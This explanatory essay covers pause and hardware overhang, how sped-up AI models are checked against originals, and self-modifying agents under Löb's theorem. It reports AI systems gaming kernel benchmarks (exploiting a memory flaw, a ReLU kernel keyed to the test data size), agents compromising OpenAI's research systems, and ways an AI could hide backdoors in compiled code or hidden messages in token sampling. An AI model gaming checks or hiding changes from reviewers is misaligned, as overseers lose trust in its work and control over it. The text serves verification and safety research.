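If developers stopped training better models for two years while chip production kept increasing computing capacity 3.4-fold a year, capacity would be nearly 12 times as large when they resumed. A company whose cluster grew at the same rate could then run 1.6 million copies of its next model instead of 140,000. People would have less experience with a small number of copies of that model before they had to deal with a large number. This is the main reason some people who worry about AI have opposed a pause.

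The size of the effect depends on whether companies would keep buying chips during a pause. They buy chips with money they earn, or expect to earn, from better models, so a long pause might discourage them from buying more. But demand for existing models could keep chip factories busy for years.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that cheap and plentiful hardware is also dangerous because more groups could afford to build a superintelligent system. More competitors would probably make the race worse. Small teams might have nobody working on safety, and regulators would find them harder to detect. McAleese concludes that slowing AI progress could do net harm if it created an overhang. But he does not recommend racing, because that would leave less time for alignment research, which he guesses lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point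 per year. He would rather slow hardware progress as well.

Others go further and argue that developers should advance AI as fast as possible. They reason that if the smartest AIs always needed nearly all the world's computing power, no single breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of them, and people would have time to adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book.

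Their main objection is that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from ape to human intelligence was gradual, but it still came too fast for other animals to adapt. In the same way, an AI that took up a large share of the world's computing power might be just clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards, there could be a thousand AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people. They argue that there is plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

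If they are right, racing does not prevent an overhang, because much of the spare capacity would come from software improvements that nobody has found yet. But those improvements would produce an even larger jump if more chips had accumulated during a pause, so the objection weakens the case for racing without showing that a pause is harmless.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that whenever a training run ends, the hardware it used may become free to run many copies of the AI, like the 140,000 in the illustration above. A pause can multiply that number, but it would be large at any rate of progress.

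Their last reply is that a pause would give alignment research time it needs. They think nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers intend, and that building more AIs sooner doesn't teach anyone how. They also think much of the research will take years because each result depends on earlier ones. McAleese argues that research becomes more useful as powerful AI gets closer, because researchers can experiment on systems more like the ones that matter, which partly counters their view. If so, a year of pause would be worth more once there are better models to study, which affects when to pause as well as whether to.

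### A model in which computing power keeps growing

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a paper dated November, puts numbers on this trade-off. The model follows an AI developer from the first system that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does. Progress depends on how much of that power goes into research:

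pace of progress = usefulness of current models × √(computing power used for research)

Because of the square root, four times the computing power only doubles the pace. The danger at any moment depends on three things:

danger = (danger of having the current model + danger of each step × pace) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Safety knowledge grows steadily, even during a pause. Gan takes two main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan presents both figures as scenario inputs, not estimates.

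In this model, a one-year pause at the start of the period delays the end by only about five months because of the overhang. Computing power quadruples during the pause, so research afterwards goes twice as fast at any given level of capability. The remaining rise in capability then takes 11 months instead of 18.

| Case | Months to the end | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
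| One-year pause, computing power keeps growing | 23 | 52% |
| One-year pause, computing power frozen | 30 | 40% |
| Common speed limit, at most a year's delay | 30 | 47% |
| Common speed limit, no maximum delay | 69 | 6% |

Gan chose the model's rate of safety learning so that a pause with frozen computing power would give 40%. The figures for a pause with growing computing power come from putting the same values into the equations. On these assumptions, the overhang removes about a third of the benefit of a one-year pause, but the pause is still much safer than racing.

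That conclusion depends heavily on progress in safety research. When Gan sets safety learning to zero, slowing down only prolongs people's exposure to dangerous systems, so racing companies would not choose to do it and a common rule would not require it. Someone who thinks researchers would learn little during a pause should therefore expect little benefit from it.

The model also leaves out what opponents of a pause fear most, which is many copies of an AI appearing at once. It calculates danger from how capable the AI is and how quickly it improves, but not from how many copies are running. In the model, a large gain in capability carries the same total danger whether it takes a week or a year, except that researchers learn more in a year. If a million copies appearing at once were much more dangerous than a thousand, the true figure for a pause with growing computing power would be higher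 than 52%, but the model can't be used to estimate how much higher.

Its results show that it matters who slows down. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only partly, and most of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring may be lost. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

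### What happened to the chips in OpenAI's pause

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. At 3.4-fold growth a year, the stock of computing power grows only about 5% in two weeks, far too little to cause a noticeable jump.

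OpenAI's second set of restrictions, imposed on August 7, is more informative. It limited work on the model Astra to more secure systems, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall, so total use dropped by only about 2%. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving their work to other models, and says that its staff described doing so.

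A partial pause need not leave chips idle. While one model is restricted, researchers can use its chips to improve other models, and they may discover methods that they can later apply to the restricted one. When the restrictions end, the company can move the chips back. The overhang for the restricted model is then as large as if the chips had stood unused, and the software may have improved too.

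OpenAI's account says that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what to do with computing power that falls under new controls, though it doesn't mention hardware overhang. A company could, for example, use that computing power to serve customers or do safety research. In Gan's model, safety research is better for reducing risk, but companies that know more about safety respond by racing faster, which cancels part of that benefit.

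### Rules that count training but not running

A pause on training would also leave companies free to run more copies of the models they already have. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a similar problem with laws that apply once a developer uses a certain amount of computing power for training. If developers get better results by running their models for longer or in more copies, a system can become much more powerful without crossing the threshold.

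The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither law counts the computing that a company uses to run the model after training. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 OpenAI's chips for running models could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, which equals the European threshold for an entire training run.

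The European rules offer a partial remedy, because the Commission can also designate a model for its abilities or its number of users. But a company that ran a million copies for its own research would not add to the number of users. California requires the largest developers to report on catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but only for models above the training threshold.

Company rules can avoid this problem by depending on what a model can do. OpenAI restricted Astra under its Preparedness Framework because of evidence about the model's cyberattack abilities, and did not cite training compute as a reason. Whether such a rule accounts for the number of copies depends on its tests. A test that gives one agent one task will produce the same score whether the company later runs a hundred copies or a million.

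## How a speed-up can be checked against the original model

When a company makes a model faster without retraining it, the faster version should give every possible output the same probability as the original does, for any input. The original therefore serves as a specification, which is an exact description of what a program should do. With a specification, programmers can sometimes go beyond testing to formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification on every input.

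How much a check can prove depends on the kind of speed-up. Some methods leave the output probabilities exactly as they were. Others reorder the arithmetic, which changes the last digits of the results, and still others save time by storing numbers less precisely.

### An exact speed-up

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, proved that this preserves the large model's output probabilities. Call the large model's probability for a token p and the small model's q. The software follows two rules:

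keep a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q)

after a rejection, draw a new token with probability proportional to max(0, p − q)

Suppose the chemist's model has written "Above 60 °C, the salt" and there are three possible next words.

| Next word | Large model (p) | Small model (q) | Drafted and kept | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decomposes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
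| melts | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| dissolves | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The small model proposes "decomposes" 70% of the time, and the software keeps five in seven of those proposals, so it keeps the word in 50% of all cases. It always keeps the other two words, because the small model proposes them less often than the large model would. In the 20% of cases where it rejects "decomposes", it picks one of the other two words with equal odds, because each is 10 percentage points short of the large model's probability. The totals then match the large model's probabilities exactly.

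The same thing happens with any pair of models. A token comes out as an accepted draft with probability min(p, q) and as a replacement with probability p − min(p, q), so its total probability is p.

The company therefore has to trust the code that applies the rules, but not the small model. A bad small model saves less time because more of its drafts are rejected, but it can't change what the large model is likely to write. If the code recorded the small model's probability for "decomposes" as 0.5 when it was really 0.7, however, it would keep every draft of that word, and the word would appear too often.

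In the example, the software accepts 80% of drafts. If that rate held throughout a text and the small model drafted five tokens at a time, each pass of the large model would produce 3.7 tokens on average. The chips would do about 1.6 times as much arithmetic, but they often have arithmetic capacity to spare while they read weights from memory. Leviathan and colleagues tried the method on an 11-billion-weight translation model, which ran 2.6 times as fast with ordinary random sampling.

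This kind of exact speed-up has a limit. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that no other method in the same family can reject fewer drafts without changing the probabilities. To go faster, engineers must either use a small model that predicts the large one better or accept some change in the output.

### Compilers that compile themselves

A proof can also cover many rounds of self-improvement, and compilers are the best example. A compiler's specification is simply that the processor instructions it produces must implement the original code. A verified compiler comes with a proof that this holds for every program it accepts.

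A compiler written in the language it compiles can compile its own code. If the first version is correct, the second does exactly what the first one's code says, so it is a correct compiler too. The same reasoning applies to every later version, so no round needs a new proof. CakeML is a verified compiler that compiles itself in this way. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, can't, because it compiles C but is written in another language.

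An ordinary compiler that repeatedly compiles itself gains little speed after the first round or two, because each version translates the code in the same way as the last. A compiler that searched through many possible translations could gain more, because a faster version could search further in the same time. Compilers produce much of the code that runs AI models, so a better one would make the models cheaper to run. The correctness proof would still hold as long as the compiler's source code stayed the same. If an AI added a new kind of optimisation to that code, it would have to prove the addition correct too.

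Flaws can pass from one version to the next in the same way as correctness. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described how to hide a backdoor, a secret way into a system. A programmer alters a compiler so that it inserts the backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program, such as the one that checks passwords. A second alteration makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself. After compiling and installing the altered compiler, the programmer restores its original source code. Anyone who reads the source code of either program will find nothing wrong, but each new version of the compiler will still contain both alterations.

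A change inserted by a compiler doesn't appear in the source code, so someone has to examine the processor instructions to find it. An AI that rewrote the software it runs on could hide a change in the same way from people who reviewed only the source code. A proof that the faster version matches the original must therefore cover the program that actually runs, and the first compiler in the chain that produced that program has to be sound.

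A proof can also be correct but leave the software too much freedom, because specifications often allow more than one outcome. Suppose a company proves that its email server shows employees all their own messages and nobody else's, but doesn't specify the order. A malicious server could leak information about the boss's inbox through the order of an employee's messages without breaking the specification. The software that runs a language model has the same freedom every time it draws a token. Code that controlled the draws could use them to pass a hidden message to another copy, while each token still appeared as often as it should. Fixing the random numbers in advance removes this freedom and lets a checker repeat the run.

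Timing can also leak information. An email server may give the right answer but take longer when the boss has more mail, so the delay hints at how much mail there is. A proof about outputs doesn't cover timing, which a speed-up is meant to change. With speculative decoding, several tokens can arrive together when the small model predicts them correctly, so an eavesdropper who saw only the timing of an encrypted reply might learn how predictable its words were. Researchers have proved that certain compilers don't introduce leaks of this kind, but only after making timing part of the specification.

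### Differences from rounding

On real chips, even an exact method is exact only up to rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But adding the two fours first and then adding 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

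A language model adds up thousands of products at every layer, in an order that can depend on how many requests the chip is handling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies this as the main reason the same request can produce different answers even with random sampling turned off. So the chemist's answer could depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

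He sent a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, and had the software always take the most probable token. The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". He then replaced the code with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

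In a separate test with a smaller model, the consistent version took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, while the usual software took 26. Thinking Machines Lab had put little work into making the consistent version faster, so the gap may shrink.

So even the original model can fail a word-for-word comparison with itself. A better test gives the original and the faster version the same text and compares their probabilities for the next token. *DiFR* (2025) develops a method for verifying a model's output despite this variation. It also sketches an extension to speculative decoding, though each variant of that technique may need a slightly different check.

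Engineers still have to decide how close is close enough. Suppose they show that at each step, the probabilities of all the possible tokens together shift by no more than one in a million. Over an answer of 20,000 tokens, the shifts could add up to at most 2%:

20,000 × 0.000001 = 0.02

That sounds reassuring, but a model that bypassed a security restriction in one task in a million could now do so in one task in fifty without exceeding the limit. A limit on the relative change is much better for rare behaviour. If no token's probability rises by more than one part in a million of its own value, the probability of any particular answer can rise by at most a factor of

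1.000001^20,000 ≈ 1.02

The rare failure would then happen at most 1.02 times in a million tasks. Arithmetic with few digits can't meet such a strict limit. If each probability could rise by one part in a thousand, the worst-case factor over 20,000 tokens would be nearly 500 million. Actual rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so an increase that large is unlikely, but the bound no longer rules it out.

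A speed-up that hardly changes a model's answers can have a larger effect on what the model learns if a company uses its output to train it further. In reinforcement learning, one program often runs the model to produce attempts at tasks while another calculates how to change the weights, and the two may round numbers differently. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's score collapsed partway through training when the researchers ignored this difference. Training went smoothly when they corrected for it statistically or made the two programs agree exactly.

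### Storing weights with fewer digits

Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, makes much larger changes than reordering sums. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1. Practical methods choose the values more carefully, often separately for each small group of weights, but they still change most weights a little. The quantised model is close to the original, and engineers have to measure how close.

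Average scores are a poor measure of this. Suppose engineers test a model on 1,000 questions before and after quantisation.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 760 | 40 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 160 |

The model scores 80% both times, although 80 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The same can happen with safety tests. A model might refuse 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests both before and after the change, but answer a different ten afterward. If the company had added filters to block the original ten, those filters might miss the new ten. Comparing the two versions question by question would reveal these differences and take no more computing than comparing the averages.

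A question-by-question comparison covers only the questions in the test. To find out whether quantisation had doubled a failure that occurs once in a million tasks, engineers would need millions of tests. In principle, a person who controlled the original's training could also deliberately choose weights that behave well at full precision and badly after a particular kind of rounding. Safety tests of the original would then miss the problem, and the company would have to repeat them on the version it ran.

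### Faults that users noticed first

Approximation can also go wrong outside the weights, as it did at Anthropic in the summer of 2025. The company's models choose each token from a shortlist of the most probable ones. The probabilities are spread across many chips, which makes them slow to sort, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the method sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

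The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A workaround from December 2024, meant for a related problem, had accidentally hidden it. Engineers removed the workaround in late August, thinking they had fixed the cause of the related problem, and Claude Haiku 3.5 then began to give worse answers.

Two other faults made this one harder to find. One came from another change meant to improve performance, which sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The other was a routing error that sent some short requests to servers set up for very long documents. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used the company's coding tool in that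 period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, which makes a test that scores only the final answer less sensitive to faults along the way.

A direct comparison exposed the sorting fault once engineers knew where to look, because the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. They also found that approximate sorting had stopped saving much time before it caused the fault, and switched to exact sorting.

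The faults made answers worse, and nothing in the company's account suggests that they changed what the models pursued. But a fault that drops the most probable token can affect safe behaviour as well as the quality of the writing. If the most probable first token of a reply to a dangerous request begins a refusal, dropping it could lead the model to start answering the request instead.

### AI-written speed-ups that cheated the test

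A speed-up is harder to check when an AI writes the faster code and benefits from passing the test. Much of this work involves writing kernels, small programs that each carry out one step of a network's calculation on a graphics chip. Engineers usually have a slower reference version in PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, and want a kernel that gives the same results in less time.

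In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system for writing kernels and claimed that some of the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the gains. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user examined the kernels and found that some were bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company admitted that its system had found a memory flaw in the testing code and used it in a number of cases to avoid the check for correct results.

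Other researchers found similar weaknesses in KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel-writing problems. *Kevin* (2025), which describes training a model to write kernels, reports that the test ran the reference version first and then let the new kernel reuse the memory that held the reference answer. A kernel that computed only part of the result could pass because the rest was already in memory.

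The test also counted an answer as correct if it was within a fixed distance of the right one, 0.01 for numbers stored in 16 bits. When all the right answers are smaller than that, a kernel can pass by returning only zeros. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found two kernels that did this, although nobody had trained the model to get a higher score. An absolute limit on changes in probability has the same weakness, because it can leave very small values unprotected.

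*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a third example. One problem is to write a faster version of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The test used only numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the size of the test data and returned the numbers unchanged, and the test credited it with a 374-fold speed-up.

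The researchers added tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, without changing the reference code. The negative numbers exposed the ReLU trick. The researchers also compared the kernels with PyTorch in a faster mode that engineers commonly use. The average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times that of PyTorch to 0.88 times, so they were now slower on average than the code they were meant to replace. Most of the fall came from the fairer comparison, since the additional tests affected only 11.6% of the problems.

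Some of the gains were real. GPT-5.5's fastest correct kernel out of five attempts beat PyTorch on 52% of single-operation problems and 65% of problems that combined several operations. A company can discard the slower kernels, so it can benefit from an AI that often fails, as long as the check reliably separates real gains from false ones.

These failures weaken the claim that speed-ups are easy to verify, though they don't refute it. The specification was available in every case, but the tests covered only a few inputs, accepted wrong answers or gave the new code access to the correct answers. An AI that repeatedly rewrites its own code has many chances to find such gaps, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone and just keeps whichever version scores best.

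### Proving AI-written kernels correct

A proof removes some of these opportunities because it covers every input. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, presented what they describe as the first tool for proving that two graphics-chip kernels are equivalent. They used it on kernels optimised by people, compilers and language models. *ProofWright* (2025) used AI agents to help prove that AI-written kernels match their specification and use memory safely.

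An untrusted AI can write the proof, because a proof assistant such as Lean checks each logical step and rejects a false proof. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way. People describe in Lean how the chip behaves and what each of its operations does. Fixed software then translates a kernel into the terms of that description. AI agents divide the translated kernel into segments and try to prove that each one computes what the PyTorch version specifies, while Lean checks both the division and the proofs.

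The system must first prove that the kernel contains no data races. A race occurs when two threads running at once use the same memory, at least one changes it, and nothing determines which goes first. In one example, a kernel of about 300 lines that multiplies two tables of numbers is missing one instruction telling the threads to wait for one another. It can pass every test on a chip where the threads happen to finish in a safe order, but fail on another chip. The attempted proof fails and identifies two threads that could collide.

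With the Chinese model GLM 5.3 writing the proofs, the system verified 10 of 12 basic kernels in one chip language. With Anthropic's Opus 5.5, it verified all five kernels in a more complicated set. The researchers then broke working kernels in 42 ways, and the system rejected every broken version. Of ten kernels taken from widely used software and adapted to suit the system, it verified nine and found a race in the tenth. That race was harmless because the program discarded the value it read, but the system rejects all races to avoid accepting a dangerous one.

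Proofs take a lot of compute. For the five complicated kernels, Opus 5.5 read an average of 107 million tokens per proof. But a company needs only one proof for a kernel that may run in a million copies of a model, whereas testing for rare faults has to be more thorough as the number of copies grows. An AI that rewrote its kernels every hour would lose much of this advantage, since each new version would need its own proof.

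The system by Zhang, Nie and colleagues treats arithmetic as exact, so its proofs don't cover rounding. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) worked with the rounded 32-bit numbers that chips use, which let them detect a difference that exact arithmetic hides. Computers have both a positive and a negative zero, and a ReLU kernel written by Opus 5 returned negative zero where the reference returned positive zero. The two compare as equal, but dividing 1 by them gives infinities of opposite sign. After the proof failed, the model corrected the kernel.

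In another case, a kernel written by GPT-5.6 Terra ignored the marker that computers use for an invalid result. The original would have passed the marker on, showing that something had gone wrong earlier. The faster kernel could have hidden the error, and GPT-5.6 Terra failed to fix this in five attempts.

Opus 5 completed the equivalence proof for all 30 kernels in the study, and GPT-5.6 Terra completed it for 18. A separate tool checked that the threads used memory safely, and both models passed this check on 23. Only 22 of Opus 5's kernels and 11 of GPT-5.6 Terra's passed both checks. The equivalence proofs apply to a version of each kernel that runs one step at a time, so they are of little use without the safety check. They also assume that the original and new kernels use the same routine for functions such as exponentials, which may not hold if the two run on different kinds of chip.

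Every such proof assumes that the description of the chip is accurate and that the formal specification matches the PyTorch code, and someone has to check both assumptions separately. In *LARK*, an AI agent wrote the formal version of the PyTorch code, and the researchers tested it instead of proving it correct. Browne and colleagues warn of misplaced confidence, because an equivalence certificate "covers only the stated specification and assumptions".

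### What it means to have the same model

These proofs cover only single kernels. To show that a whole service still runs the original model, engineers would also have to check how the chips exchange results, how the software draws tokens and which server receives each request. Anthropic's routing error sent some requests to servers with the wrong settings, which could have happened even if every kernel had been correct. Nobody has yet proved that a whole service runs the original model for a large commercial model, but engineers can check each part separately against a definite right answer.

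If they succeeded, tests of the slow model would apply fully to the fast one. A company that had spent a year studying how the chemist's model responds to dangerous requests would not have to start again after moving it to new chips, because each response would be exactly as likely as before. After an approximate speed-up, the old tests would still be good evidence about common behaviour, but much weaker evidence about a failure that occurs once in a million tasks.

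A proof of equivalence shows that the sped-up model matches the original, but it doesn't show that either is safe. For example, if the original tends to produce convincing explanations over true ones, a version that always told the truth would fail the check.

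## Why a new architecture or new training is harder to check

To stop the chemist's model from favoring convincing explanations, a company would have to retrain it, and the retrained model is supposed to give different answers. Suppose the company compares the two versions and finds that they disagree on 3,000 of 10,000 questions about batteries. Some of the disagreements are improvements and others may be new faults, but the comparison doesn't show which. A chemist would have to decide which answer was right in each of the 3,000 pairs, and in some cases that would mean building a battery.

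A list of properties that the new model must share with the old one would help, but some properties are hard to state precisely. A programmer can enforce "never writes to a file outside this folder" with ordinary software, while "has the same goals" is too vague to enforce that way. A usable definition would be a condition on a network's weights that holds for every network with a given goal and fails for every other, and nobody knows how to write one.

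Requiring similar weights wouldn't work as a check that a new system has kept the old one's goals. If engineers swap two neurons (the small units that make up a layer) along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same. Requiring similar behaviour in tests wouldn't work either, because systems with different goals can act alike in every situation anyone has tried. While keys were scarce, the AI that had learned to collect them acted just like one that had learned to open chests.

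Turchin lists four forms a goal might take inside an AI: a sealed component that issues rewards, a written text, knowledge spread through the whole system, or the values of an uploaded human mind. A written text is the easiest to copy into a new design, but an AI with that design may interpret it differently. Turchin gives the example of a robot that has to remove all spheres from a room and decides that its owner's head is a sphere. A goal can also change when an AI has to re-encode it for a new architecture. As with retraining, the AI would then have no reason to undo the change.

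### The Gödel machine

In theory, an AI could have its goal written down from the start and change itself only when it could prove that the change served that goal. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program of this kind. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its goal is a formula, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

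utility = expected value of r(now) + … + r(T)

Here r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a second program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe what each hardware instruction does, what resources computation uses, which inputs count as rewards, what is known about the environment, and the machine's initial code.

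The search program generates possible replacements for the code and proofs about them. It stops when it has proved that switching to a replacement now would give higher utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes continuing the search, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting for a better replacement. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's limited resources.

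The machine has to pass up any improvement it can't prove useful. Some proofs would take more time or memory than it has. Others don't exist, because any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as the logician Kurt Gödel showed.

How much this matters depends on the change. To prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one, the machine needs axioms only about code and hardware. To prove that a new neural network would explain battery failures better, it would also need axioms about batteries and the people who use the explanations, and nobody has a complete and accurate list of those. Schmidhuber notes that the machine can use provably good speed-ups to any part of its initial software, including the parts that cause the largest delays.

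### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Accurate axioms would not be enough if the successor also had to make decisions by proving things. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a draft paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on this problem. A tiling agent approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to define such an agent in formal logic fails.

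In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain the failure with a simple design. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The component can propose another action if it supplies a proof, in a formal system T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if the proof is faulty. As long as everything T proves is true, the agent never expects to do worse than the default.

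Now suppose the component proposes that the agent replace itself with a successor that has the same design and also uses T. The agent can't predict the successor's choices, because the successor will observe things the agent hasn't. But by reading the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will either take its default action or take one that T proves to be at least as good. To conclude that the action really is at least as good, the agent needs a principle that covers every statement X:

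if T proves X, then X is true

Anyone who relies on T already accepts this principle, but T can't safely include it. If X is "0 = 1", the principle becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, this means that T never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed that a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about itself only if it contains a contradiction. A system with a contradiction can prove anything, including that a disastrous successor is safe.

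By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. The agent therefore can't approve its successor on the general ground that the successor will act only on sound proofs. An agent that reasons with ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can't use this argument to approve even an obviously harmless rewrite.

Letting the agent assume the principle anyway leads to absurd decisions. Suppose its only goal is that a button gets pressed at some point. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will face the same choice again with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that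 uses ZFC can't prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button.

### Why an exact speed-up avoids most of this

Suppose the agent is considering replacing its program f with a faster program g, and proves by comparing their code that

for every input x, g(x) = f(x)

The proof doesn't depend on whether f makes good decisions or whether the theorems behind those decisions are true. Call the total value of f's decisions V, which may be unknown. The decisions of g have the same value. If running f costs three units of utility in electricity and running g costs one, then

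utility of g − utility of f = (V − 1) − (V − 3) = 2

Because V cancels out, the agent can approve the change without judging any future decisions, and it doesn't need the principle that T can't include. If the successor decided differently, V would not cancel, and the agent would have to show that the successor's decisions were at least as good as its own. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to showing this.

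This argument compares g with f, not with doing nothing. If the agent had to prove that its faster version would do at least as well as the default, it would run into Löb's theorem again. But it would have the same trouble proving this about its present version. The procrastination paradox shows this, because the agent in it never changes its code.

The cancellation also assumes that acting sooner doesn't change what the decisions achieve. Suppose a program searches for proofs for an hour and then acts on the best one. On faster hardware it will find more proofs in the hour and may act differently, even though each step of the search gives the same result as before. The agent would then have to judge those new actions. It must also check that a faster proof checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one. If the new checker accepts proofs from a stronger formal system, the agent has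 to judge whether that system's theorems are true.

### Partial answers to the obstacle

One way around Löb's theorem is to use a different formal system for each successor. The base system, T₀, is ZFC. T₁ is T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. But after seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

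Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising sequence of systems that can continue indefinitely. Each system can prove that the next one's theorems are true, provided they have the form "at every time t, X holds" and a computer can check X for any given t. X could be "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" if a computer could in principle simulate the environment. The goal of pressing the button at some time doesn't fit this form, because no finite wait would show that it had failed.

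Agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs avoid Löb's theorem, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out, but they don't necessarily avoid the procrastination paradox. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system to get around the obstacle from Löb's theorem, and it turned out to have the paradox in almost the same form.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that certain agents have no incentive to modify themselves. These agents use updateless decision theory, so they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. The most realistic proof requires the agent to know how it will decide later, but not what it will do.

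That proof needs strong assumptions. The agent's reward must depend on what it does, not on how it thinks, and each self-modification can change the response to only one observation. Before the agent knows which action is best, it must also expect that action to be at least as valuable as it will really be. Demski and colleagues compare this to a chess player who knows how good the next move will be before finding it. The result could help show that an AI would leave its safeguards in place. It is less useful for judging an upgrade, because changing one response is very different from adopting a better way of thinking.

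Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to claims that an agent could work out but hasn't yet, such as whether a program that nobody has run will return an even number. It adjusts these probabilities as it computes more, and no easily computed betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. This lets an agent hold reasonable beliefs about its own future beliefs without the contradictions that arise in a system like T.

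However, logical induction's early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a problem for an agent that decides by asking what it would have committed to at the start. Logical induction also covers only a finite number of statements at any moment, and a full description of the agent's own beliefs is far longer than any of them. Demski and a colleague combined it with updateless decision theory, but the resulting version was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues say tiling theorems are still far from offering much practical advice.

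Löb's theorem does not stop a company from training a new language model, because companies rely on tests instead of proofs. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect a self-improving AI to use formal logic when it needs very high confidence in a property of its successor's code. The AI would still have to state that property, and every result above assumes an agent whose utility function is already written down.

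### What tests and inspection can establish

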